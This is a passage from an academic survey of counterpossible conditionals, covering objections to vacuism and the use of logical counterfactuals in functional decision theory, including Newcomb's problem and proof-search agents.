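The study is weaker evidence against vacuism than it may seem. About half of the biologists (35 of 69) thought fractional rabbits were metaphysically possible, so for them the conditionals were ordinary counterfactuals. The researchers found no significant link between this opinion and the verdict on extinction, which suggests that people don't check whether an antecedent is possible before judging a conditional. But Williamson also thinks that we don't check, and McLoone and colleagues accept that the biologists may have used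 Williamson's rules. They argue that the rules can't be misleading people here, because the verdicts rest on correct mathematics. A vacuist can answer that the mathematics shows only that the population would survive. To conclude that "it would go extinct" is false, we must also assume that the two conditionals can't both be true, which is the point in dispute. The study also doesn't test conditionals about logic, on which the researchers say their own theory gives no guidance.

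### Emery and Hill's pragmatic explanation

Emery and Hill explain the apparent differences by what speakers communicate rather than what their sentences literally mean. Kocurek gives the example of telling a friend who is worried about a race, "if you lose, you lose". This is a tautology, so the friend will look for something informative you might have meant, perhaps that losing is no disaster. Similarly, people who hear a trivially true counterpossible look for a related, more interesting claim and judge that instead.

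Kocurek objects that this kind of implied message usually disappears when we deny the sentence. "It's not the case that if you lose, you lose" sounds terrible, but it sounds fine to deny that Hobbes would have ended world hunger if he had squared the circle. Conditionals about logics behave like the one about Hobbes. A lecturer can tell a class, "It's not true that if LP were correct, you couldn't infer p from 'not not p'", and the class will understand this as a correction.

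Kocurek also complains that the account leaves the implied message unspecified. For conditionals about rival logics, an obvious candidate is that a given inference is or isn't valid in the named logic. A vacuist who accepts classical logic already believes that explosion is invalid in LP and that the step from "not not p" to p is valid in it. These beliefs would explain all six verdicts. The vacuist would still have to explain how "it's not true that" can apply to the implied message but not to the literal one.

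### Supposing that another world is actual

Some counterfactuals can be read epistemically, as claims about what follows from someone's evidence. Williamson mostly sets these readings aside. In Kocurek's example, a detective has narrowed the suspects to Jones and Smith and brings both in for questioning. Smith turns out to have been in another country, so Jones did it. When someone asks why Smith was brought in, the detective says, "If it hadn't been Jones, it would have been Smith." This is true as a remark about the evidence but false as a remark about what would have happened, because Smith would still have been abroad. Barbara Vetter argues that counterpossibles are non-trivial on their epistemic reading and vacuously true on the other reading.

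Sandgren and Tanaka's method begins by supposing that a world with the named logic is actual, which resembles supposing that things have in fact turned out that way. If A to F are epistemic, a vacuist can accept all six verdicts and still say that every counterpossible is true on the reading Williamson discusses. The verdicts also stay the same in the indicative, the usual form for this kind of supposition, which helps the vacuist. For example, "if LP is correct, explosion is invalid" is as acceptable as B.

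However, the detective's remark is true only relative to what the detective knew at the time, and B's truth doesn't seem to depend on anyone's evidence. A logician who is certain that LP is wrong can accept B as readily as one who is undecided.

The word "actually" raises another problem. A classical logician can say, "If LP were correct, fewer inferences would be valid than are actually valid." If the LP world counted as actual throughout, "actually valid" would mean valid in LP, and the sentence would be false. The indicative version, "if LP is correct, fewer inferences are valid than are actually valid", sounds wrong. So the subjunctive conditional seems to have a non-epistemic reading. It doesn't seem trivial either, since it would be natural to reject the same sentence with "more" in place of "fewer". Kocurek and Jerzak use a parallel example about the number of planets to reject a theory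 that treats the supposed world as actual. An epistemic reading may therefore explain A to F but not closely related sentences like this one.

### Whether counterlogicals change the subject

Kocurek and Jerzak's own theory lets a vacuist accept the verdicts without appealing to evidence. It grew out of an objection to non-trivial counterlogicals, which is that we describe imagined situations in our own language. Saul Kripke pointed out that if people had used "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" for different objects, Hesperus would still have been Phosphorus, because both are our names for Venus. The objection applies the same point to logical words. Take the continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets that the standard axioms neither prove nor refute. It seems false that if intuitionistic logic were correct, the continuum hypothesis would still be either true or not true. But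 if "or" and "not" keep their classical meanings, the hypothesis would still be either true or not true, whatever that sentence meant to people who reasoned intuitionistically.

W. V. Quine made the same complaint about rival logics in general. He thought that someone who tries to deny a law of classical logic only changes the subject. If the people of some city accepted "P or Q" only when they accepted both P and Q, we would conclude that their "or" means "and", not that they had discovered a new logic.

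Kocurek and Jerzak agree that the meanings change, but they deny that this makes the conditionals trivial. In 2006 astronomers redefined "planet" to exclude Pluto. Someone who approved might have said that if Pluto were a planet, Ceres and Eris would be too. This conditional is false if we keep the new definition and imagine Pluto with a different orbit, because Ceres and Eris would be unaffected. It's true if we keep the orbits and change the definition, and it was the astronomers' reason for the change. The second reading is convention-shifting, meaning that the antecedent changes what the words in the conditional mean. Kocurek and Jerzak extend this kind of reading to logical words.

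In their theory, a sentence is true or false at a pair of a possible world and a convention. The convention assigns a set of worlds to each simple sentence and an operation on sets of worlds to each logical word. On a classical convention, "not" turns a set of worlds into the set of all worlds outside it, and "and" turns two sets into their overlap. "If A were so, B would be so" is true when B is true at all the closest pairs where A is true, and the conventions in those pairs may differ from ours. An argument is valid when it preserves truth at every pair with a classical convention, so the background logic is still classical.

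Kocurek and Jerzak prove that this theory validates exactly the same arguments as a basic theory with impossible worlds. The two theories differ once we add a device for holding meanings fixed, because every counterlogical then becomes vacuously true on this theory. A vacuist who adopts it can say that B is true and C false when their antecedents shift the conventions, and that otherwise Williamson is right about both.

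They present their view as a rephrasing of Sandgren and Tanaka's distinction. An antecedent may be impossible by the logic we accept, or by the logic we suppose when we consider it. Only the second kind of impossibility makes a conditional vacuous. "The Liar sentence is both true and not true" is impossible by classical logic but acceptable if we reinterpret "and" and "not". If we add "on the classical interpretation of those words", it's impossible by the supposed logic too.

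The rephrasing leaves out part of the original. It classifies antecedents by which logic they conflict with, so it has no separate category for a world that has different laws but breaks none of ours. Its notion of impossibility also causes trouble with LP. Kocurek and Jerzak count a sentence as impossible by a logic when its negation is valid in that logic. But "not both A and not A" is valid in LP, even though LP allows "A and not A" to be true. So the contradictions that LP was designed to permit would count as impossible in LP. Kocurek and Jerzak acknowledge in a note that the test is debatable for LP. Sandgren and Tanaka's notion of a violation avoids the problem, because when "A and not A" is true in LP, its negation is true too, so no law is broken.

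Kocurek and Jerzak also disagree with Sandgren and Tanaka, who allow worlds that break their own laws. In Kocurek and Jerzak's view, a conditional that supposes such a world is vacuous unless its logical words change meaning, because they assume that logical words get their meanings from the laws they obey. They admit that this assumption is controversial. One of their reviewers pointed out that a person who infers "Amber is mean" from "Amber is a cat" doesn't mean anything unusual by "cat", and Kocurek and Jerzak grant that small disagreements about logic may also leave meanings unchanged.

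## Logical counterfactuals in decision theory

Philosophers usually argue about counterlogicals to work out what conditionals mean, but some decision theorists want to use them to make choices. They imagine an agent that is a deterministic program and can read its own code. Its code and inputs determine which act it returns, just as arithmetic determines the sum of 6288 and 1048. To compare two acts, the program has to work out what would happen if it returned each one. For at least one act, this means supposing that a fixed computation has an output it can't have. Decision theorists use the term "logical counterfactual" for a claim about what would follow from such a supposition.

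Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, argue that decision theory needs such conditionals. In their main example, two identical programs play a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Under causal decision theory (CDT), the standard academic theory, an agent evaluates an act by what it would physically cause. Neither program's act causes the other's, so each program assigns its opponent a fixed probability p of cooperating, whatever it does itself. Cooperating is then worth 2p and defecting 2p + 1, so both programs defect and each gets 1.

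CDT's calculation includes cases where two identical programs with identical inputs return different acts, which is impossible. Soares and Fallenstein think each program should instead suppose that the programs' shared algorithm returns something else, which changes both acts at once.

### Newcomb's problem

In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) turn this idea into a general theory. According to functional decision theory (FDT), an agent should choose as if it were choosing the output of its own decision algorithm. They illustrate it with Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take both boxes ("two-boxing") or only the opaque one ("one-boxing"). A predictor who is right 99 percent of the time has already put the million in the opaque box if she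 predicted one-boxing, and left it empty otherwise.

CDT recommends two-boxing, because nothing the agent does now can change what is in the box, and taking both always brings an extra $1,000. An FDT agent reasons that the predictor has an accurate model of its algorithm, so if the algorithm returned something else, the prediction would probably have been different too:

- If the algorithm returned "one-box", the opaque box would be full with probability 0.99. One-boxing is therefore worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000.
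- If the algorithm returned "two-box", the opaque box would be full with probability 0.01. Two-boxing is therefore worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

So the agent takes one box. But if FDT's algorithm returns "one-box", that output is mathematically necessary, so the $11,000 figure is what would follow from an impossibility.

Under vacuism, every counterpossible is true. It is then true that if the algorithm returned "two-box", the agent would get $1,000, but it is equally true that the agent would get $1,001,000, or a billion. Wolfgang Schwarz (2018) makes this objection in *On Functional Decision Theory*, where he compares FDT's suppositions with the mathematician's supposition that there is a largest prime, from which any conclusion follows. If FDT's suppositions work the same way, then supposing that FDT recommended two-boxing lets us conclude that the opaque box would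 be empty, that it would contain a million dollars and that it would contain a round square.

Being unsure what it will do doesn't help the agent much. Suppose it is 90 percent confident that its algorithm returns "one-box", and it accepts vacuism. It must then be at least 90 percent confident that two-boxing would bring $1,000, and also at least 90 percent confident that it would bring $1,001,000. These confidence levels can't serve as the probabilities of rival outcomes, because they add up to more than 1.

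Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody has a satisfactory account of counterpossible reasoning, and call this "the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT". They consider the difficulty technical rather than philosophical, because mathematicians reason comfortably about unsettled conjectures even though either the conjecture or its negation is impossible. This comparison is weak support, because an agent that knows its output also knows which outputs are impossible, while the mathematicians don't yet know whether the conjecture or its negation is. Soares and Fallenstein give a better example. We can imagine how internet cryptography would fail if P were equal to NP (roughly, if every problem whose solutions are easy to check were easy to solve). What we imagine would still seem right after someone had proved that P and NP are different.

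Yudkowsky and Soares also reply that CDT has a similar problem, because a deterministic agent can perform only one physical act. But a different physical act conflicts with the past and the laws of nature and needn't conflict with mathematics, so vacuism doesn't make conditionals about that act trivial.

### Graphs and proof search

Soares and Fallenstein discuss two ways for an agent to work out the consequences of a different output. One uses a graph, in which points stand for facts and arrows show what depends on what. For the Prisoner's Dilemma, they draw a point for the shared algorithm, with arrows to both players' acts. To evaluate an output, the agent sets that point to the output and follows the arrows.

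It is hard to know where the arrows in the graph should go. The agent would have to recognize its own algorithm in an opponent even if the opponent's code were disguised or in another programming language. The graph would also need an arrow from the agent's algorithm to an opponent that copies the agent 80 percent of the time and does the opposite otherwise. Some algorithms correlate with the agent's without referring to it, and Soares and Fallenstein have no rule for how a change in one should affect the others. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that the agent already has the right graph. Their calculation for Newcomb's problem works because that graph has an arrow from the algorithm to the prediction.

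Proof search treats the whole environment as a program that contains the agent and computes an outcome, so it doesn't need a graph. Starting with the best outcome, it looks for an act for which Peano Arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, proves "if the agent returns this act, this outcome results". If it finds no such act, it moves to the next-best outcome. In the Prisoner's Dilemma between identical programs, it finds no proof that either act brings 3. It then finds a proof that cooperating brings 2, so it cooperates.

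The "if" in these proofs is the material conditional, which is true whenever its antecedent is false. This creates a formal counterpart of vacuous truth. Suppose the acts High, Med and Low yield 3, 2 and 1, and we use the search to find the best act for a program that always returns Low. From the axioms we can prove that the program doesn't return Med, so we can also prove that if it returns Med, the outcome is 3. If the search tries Med before High, it recommends Med, which yields only 2.

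An agent that uses the search to choose its own act can't make this mistake. Suppose the axioms proved that the agent doesn't return some act A. They would then also prove that A leads to the best outcome, so the search would return either A or another act that provably leads to the best outcome. Returning A would contradict the proof. So either the agent gets the best outcome anyway, or there is no such misleading proof.

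That is a success, but it doesn't extend to Newcomb's problem with a fallible predictor, where the agent needs to calculate an expected value rather than prove that an act leads to a particular outcome. Soares and Fallenstein suggest calculating it by assuming that the algorithm returns a given act, but that assumption has probability zero if the algorithm doesn't return that act. They are left asking "Which laws of logic, precisely, are violated", and how the violation affects everything else.

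### What kind of impossibility FDT supposes

Sandgren and Tanaka's distinction between worlds with different laws and worlds that break ours is relevant to the question about violated laws. None of these decision theorists uses it, and Sandgren and Tanaka don't discuss FDT in their paper, so the classification below is an inference from Sandgren and Tanaka's view.

"This function returns 'two-box'" doesn't mention a rival logic. It resembles the antecedent of G ("If I was human and not human, pigs would fly"), which may break the laws of logic but doesn't change them. The two-step evaluation of conditionals about rival logics doesn't help here, because there is no named logic to suppose correct, and asking what a logic's laws make impossible wouldn't tell us whether the opaque box is full.

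A supposition can be mathematically impossible without being logically impossible. To derive what a function returns, we need its code and the axioms of arithmetic as well as logic. If we falsely suppose that the function returns "two-box" and keep its code and all the axioms, the supposition contradicts itself, and the conditional is a counterlogical. If we let some axiom fail, the supposition is still mathematically impossible but needn't break any law of logic, unless we count arithmetic as part of logic. FDT seems to need the self-contradictory version because, as Schwarz points out, an agent unsure whether 0 = 1 could hardly evaluate its options.

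An FDT agent could try to contain the contradiction as Sandgren and Tanaka do in arithmetic, by keeping the usual rules of computation and supposing that its own algorithm violates them.

But the agent would then have to decide what else breaks the rules. If the predictor runs a copy of the algorithm, the copy should presumably break them in the same way. Suppose instead that the predictor runs a different program that provably gives the same answers. The ordinary rules guarantee that the two programs agree, but the agent has supposed that one of them breaks those rules. The opaque box is probably empty if the predictor's program breaks them too, and probably full if it doesn't, in which case two-boxing looks better.

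Schwarz similarly asks whether FDT's outputs in other decision problems can also change. If they can, FDT might recommend an act because of the advantages of a different act in a different problem. Classifying the supposition as a violation doesn't answer either question.

More recent formal work also leaves this open. Huang and Wen assign truth values freely at worlds that violate classical logic. This prevents the conditionals from being trivial, but it allows both a model where the opaque box is empty and one where it is full.

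Since explosion seems to cause the trouble, we might try replacing classical logic with a paraconsistent logic, one that rejects explosion, such as LP. To fix the proof search, we would also need a different conditional, perhaps one from relevant logic, because in LP "not A" still implies "not A, or B", which is all that the material conditional "if A, then B" means.

If we chose a logic for FDT because it gave only the answers we find intuitive, we would still need to know what its conditionals mean and why an agent should rely on them. In the AI Alignment Forum post *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*, Chris_Leong (2019) therefore starts with the philosophical foundation and leaves most of the formal work for later.

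### Whether the agent could have had another algorithm

Kocurek (2024), in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, questions whether FDT needs impossible suppositions. Kocurek favours CDT but grants FDT's verdicts for the sake of argument. "If the president had been a woman" can mean that the actual president was a woman or that someone else was president. "If the agent's algorithm had returned 'two-box'" is similarly ambiguous. It can be about the function the agent actually uses, which can't return a different output, or about whichever algorithm the agent would have had. The second supposition is possible, since the agent could have had a different algorithm. Kocurek thinks this reading is arguably enough to support one-boxing. It also suits most people better, since they don't know which algorithm they use.

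Yudkowsky and Soares considered and rejected the question "what if I used a different decision function?" They argue that because the predictor examined the actual function, the agent would still have to imagine the predictor treating that function as if it behaved differently. That follows only if the agent changes functions after the prediction. If it had used a different function all along, the predictor would have examined that one.

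Kocurek's possible reading doesn't always give FDT's answer, though. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine two calculators on different sides of the universe that do the same sum but have no common origin. Suppose two identical programs, also with no common origin, play a Prisoner's Dilemma. If one had run a different algorithm, the other would presumably still have run its own, so on the possible reading each program should defect. To get cooperation, an FDT agent needs to suppose that the function itself returns a different output.

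The impossibility also returns if the agent is certain that it would have the same algorithm even if the output were different. Kocurek calls this assumption *Counterfactual Robustness*. With a few modest additions, it makes the two readings equivalent. Kocurek notes that it violates Nolan's condition that every possible world is closer than any impossible one, because the agent skips possible worlds where it has another algorithm. The assumption is rarely right for people, but Kocurek thinks it may be more reasonable for artificial agents that can read their source code. Levinstein and Soares (2020) also defend FDT in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, and Kocurek quotes their admission that FDT needs a better theory of counterpossibles.

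Even an agent that has read its code can reject the assumption. It can reason that if it had chosen differently, it would have had different code and would have read that code instead. This avoids logical counterfactuals. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) takes a similar approach to games. When an agent considers an act it has no chance of choosing, it infers that it must be in a different universe. On this approach, mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma.

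However, the other universe may differ in ways that shouldn't affect the choice. Suppose an agent has learned from long experience that going left pays $10 and going right pays $5. A program that would still go right after all that experience may be most likely to exist in a strange world where going right pays $100, but that gives the agent no reason to go right in this world.

### Keeping the probabilities coherent

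If FDT does need impossible suppositions, it also has to assign probabilities under them, and Schwarz doubts that it can. An agent that supposes its algorithm returns "two-box" presumably stays certain of the axioms of arithmetic. Given the code, those axioms entail that the algorithm doesn't return "two-box". A classical probability function that gives the axioms probability 1 must also give probability 1 to whatever they entail, so the agent's revised beliefs aren't classical probabilities. Yudkowsky and Soares defend FDT partly by appealing to a theorem of James Joyce's, but Schwarz says the theorem assumes that the revised beliefs are classical probabilities.

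Kocurek discusses the simpler case of supposing "A and not A". Under this supposition, "A" and "not A" should both have probability 1, but by the probability axioms, the probability of "not A" is 1 minus that of "A". Kocurek applies the convention-shifting approach here too, answering that the theorist uses "not" classically when stating the axioms, but the agent may interpret it differently when supposing something impossible. The agent's "A and not A" can then have probability 1 while the theorist's has probability 0, so the axioms still hold.

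The answer shows that a counterlogical supposition needn't produce incoherent probabilities, but it works less well for FDT than for "A and not A". "This function returns 'two-box'" contains no "and" or "not" to reinterpret, so the agent would have to reinterpret the function's name or the word "returns". Doing so wouldn't help it work out what is in the opaque box, just as redefining "planet" didn't change Pluto's orbit. Kocurek and Jerzak's theory allows the imagined world to change along with the meanings, but the agent must still know which combinations of world and meaning to consider.

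Kocurek accepts that this part of the problem remains, because what counts as a reasonable reinterpretation depends on context. One suggestion is that artificial agents could use machine learning to find which graphs or orderings of worlds bring them the most utility in typical problems. Kocurek would still prefer an account of how an agent should judge the probability of a counterpossible.
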